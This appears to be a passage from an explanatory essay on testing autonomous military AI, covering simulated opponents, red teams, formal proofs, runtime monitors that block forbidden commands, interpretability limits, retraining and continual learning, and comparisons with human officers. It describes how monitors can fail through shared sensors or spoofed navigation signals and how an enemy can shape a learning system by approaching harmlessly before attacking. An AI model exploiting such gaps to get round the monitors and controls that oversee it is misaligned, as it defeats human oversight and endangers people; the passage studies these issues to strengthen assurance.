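A tester who shows a recognition model a picture of a tank knows the right answer, but the right move in a confrontation depends on how the other side would have responded to each option. Suppose the vessel moves back five miles and a foreign warship then leaves. The move may have reassured the warship's captain, but the captain may have been about to leave anyway, or might have left sooner if the vessel had stayed put. The tester can't tell which, because they see only what happened after the vessel moved back.

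In a simulation, the tester can return to the same moment and try the other action. But the simulated captain's response comes from the tester's assumptions, and those can determine which system does better in the test. The table shows how often two hypothetical policies end a confrontation peacefully.

| Simulated captains | Moving back | Standing firm |
|---|---|---|
| All afraid of being attacked | 90% | 40% |
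| All looking for an opportunity | 20% | 80% |
| Four-fifths afraid, one-fifth looking for an opportunity | 76% | 48% |
| One-fifth afraid, four-fifths looking for an opportunity | 34% | 72% |

The two policies are the same in the last two rows, but their ranking reverses. Testers should therefore publish the results for each type of opponent as well as the average, and a commander who doesn't know which type they face shouldn't rely on the average.

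Comparing a system's answers with those of experts doesn't fully solve the problem. The nuclear benchmark had no expert answers to use as a baseline, and its paper notes that even experts can disagree starkly. The benchmark measured how a model's choices varied and what changed them, without scoring whether the choices were right.

Testers can still catch some bad judgment without knowing the right answer, by changing one detail at a time. The system shouldn't rate a warship as more dangerous when its guns point away from the vessel than when they point at it, and changing the order of the options in a prompt shouldn't change the advice. A system that fails such a check has a fault, but one that passes may still overestimate the danger in both warship cases.

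### What each method can establish

Scenario testing is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see, so that they can't tune a model to pass the test. This set must include examples unlike those in training. Testers can also have a hostile team try to make the system fail. If the team finds no flaw, the system may be sound, or the team may have tried the wrong attacks.

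Formal proof can rule out failures, at least for simple limits. In model checking, one type of formal proof, engineers build a finite model of the system and a computer examines every state the model can reach. If a firing rule depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations, and the computer can confirm that none of them permits a shot outside the marked area. Because the computer checks every combination, the 3/n rule for sampled tests doesn't apply.

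But the proof applies to the position the software calculates. If an enemy transmits false satellite navigation signals, the vessel may fire outside the real area while still obeying the rule. The Department of Defense also cautions that formal methods can demand too much computing power for very large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Formal methods can't prove that a system judges intent correctly, because nobody can write that requirement as a formula.

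Examining the inside of a learned model can't yet verify that it will show restraint or stand down. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare the problem with nuclear inspections. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. There is no comparable measurement for harmful behaviour in AI. Researchers are trying to translate the workings of neural networks into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

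A monitor is a small program that sits between the targeting software and the weapon and blocks forbidden commands. Its main advantage is its small size. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorously tested software contains 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines of code in the F-35 fighter would contain at least 2,000 errors, while a monitor of 2,000 lines would average at most one. Engineers may also be able to prove that the monitor is correct, which they could never do for the learned model behind it.

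Adding a monitor can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the targeting software requests a forbidden shot in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the monitor fails to block fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those requests. If the two fail independently, the vessel fires a forbidden shot less than once in a million encounters. Testers can support each of these limits with 3,000 trials without a failure, instead of 3 million on the whole vessel, though they can be only about 90 per cent confident that both limits hold. The smaller number of trials is not enough if both programs rely on the same satellite receiver, since one false signal would make both fail at once.

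A monitor can enforce only limits that someone has been able to specify. It will stop a shot outside the permitted area, but it can't detect that an aircraft inside the area is an airliner. Engineers also have to decide what happens after it intervenes. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. If a monitor shuts down a weapon's software and an officer has to take over during a crisis, testers need to include that officer in the trials.

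Field trials show how well a system works with real sensors, bad weather and poor maintenance. However, they are few, safety rules exclude the most dangerous encounters, and a colleague plays the enemy captain. A navy could collect more data by running the software on ordinary patrols with the weapons disconnected and recording when it would have fired. This would give good evidence about false alarms in those waters in peacetime, but little about de-escalation, because the other ships would never respond to the software's decisions.

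The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continued monitoring and testing after a system enters service. That makes sense, but a navy might discover a weapon's first serious fault when the weapon kills someone. The limits on area, time and number of shots should therefore be tightest when the system is new.

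Since no method covers everything, testers can combine their results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to its evidence. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose such a framework, meant to let the Pentagon field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. For a weapon, the most useful part of an assurance case may be the claims with little or no evidence. Extensive testing of speed and accuracy can't make up for an untested assumption that the weapon will recognise when a fight has ended.

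### Testing again after a change

A retrained model may behave differently from the model it replaces. According to the Department of Defense's manual, training can produce different models even from the same data. If the old model completed 30,000 trials without a failure, engineers can't assume the new one would do the same. Compressing a model to fit a drone's small computer may also change its behaviour. If engineers keep a monitor separate from the model, a proof about the monitor remains valid after a model update as long as the monitor and the proof's assumptions stay the same, which leaves less to retest.

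The problem is worse if a system keeps learning in service, because tests show only how it behaved on the day it was tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid everything brown. A system can also forget rare but important situations. A patrol vessel might no longer recognise an attack after six months among fishing boats, or a surrender after six months of combat. An enemy can also influence what a system learns, as Homeland Security News Wire points out, for example by approaching harmlessly many times before attacking.

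A safer arrangement is to stop the model from learning at sea, collect the data, retrain the model ashore and test it before release. The model would then adapt more slowly, which could matter if the enemy changes tactics every week.

Sometimes a system's mission changes while its software stays the same. According to the Department of Defense, operators worked out how to use the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, originally built to hit fixed targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. Testers have to find out whether an autonomous system can handle such a change, because no operator is in continuous control to adjust. A vessel that passed its tests as a peacetime harbour guard would need new tests before it joined a blockade.

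The Department of Defense's manual calls for detecting when incoming data start to differ from earlier data, and for ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. These precautions help, but a change in the data is only a warning that the old test results may no longer apply, and the earlier version may be worse at recognising a new enemy weapon.

American test guidance has a large gap in its coverage of language models. The manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The 2025 guidebook leaves out decision aids that don't act physically. Neither document therefore covers a language model that advises a headquarters during a crisis, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't clearly cover one either.

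### Human commanders don't pass such tests either

Supporters of automation can fairly point out that no captain has ever shown a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Navies promote officers based on courses, exercises and supervised service, and some later make fatal mistakes, as officers on the Vincennes and the Stark did. A navy that demanded 30,000 clean trials only from machines might reject a machine that made fewer mistakes than the officers it would replace.

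The objection is strongest when people and machines do the same well-defined job, because comparing them takes far fewer trials than proving that either is nearly perfect. If officers misjudged 10 per cent of a set of difficult contacts and the software misjudged 5 per cent, about 430 contacts for each would usually reveal the difference. But a test of that size couldn't show which was more likely to make a very rare and catastrophic mistake.

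Passing an exam is also weaker evidence of competence in software than in a person. An officer who handles ten varied exercises well will probably cope with an eleventh, and examiners have long experience of human mistakes. Software can pass for the wrong reason. In another of the Department of Defense's examples, a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs may instead be reacting to a certain shade of red. The guidebook recommends human performance as a baseline for testing machines, but says that suitable human standards may not exist or may not apply to machines.

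Identical copies of software also share the same flaws, so they can all make the same error. People can share a mistaken belief too, but one person may still doubt what the others accept, as Petrov did.

The Department of Defense recommends certifying a system task by task, as in human training, and withholding approval for tasks where it hasn't proved trustworthy. A navy could then let a vessel shoot down missiles within a marked area and require it to stop within two seconds of receiving an order, because testers can check both limits. An officer would still decide whether the enemy was trying to end the fight. Nobody can verify the officer's judgment to an error rate of 1 in 10,000 either, but one officer's mistake isn't automatically repeated on every other vessel in the fleet.
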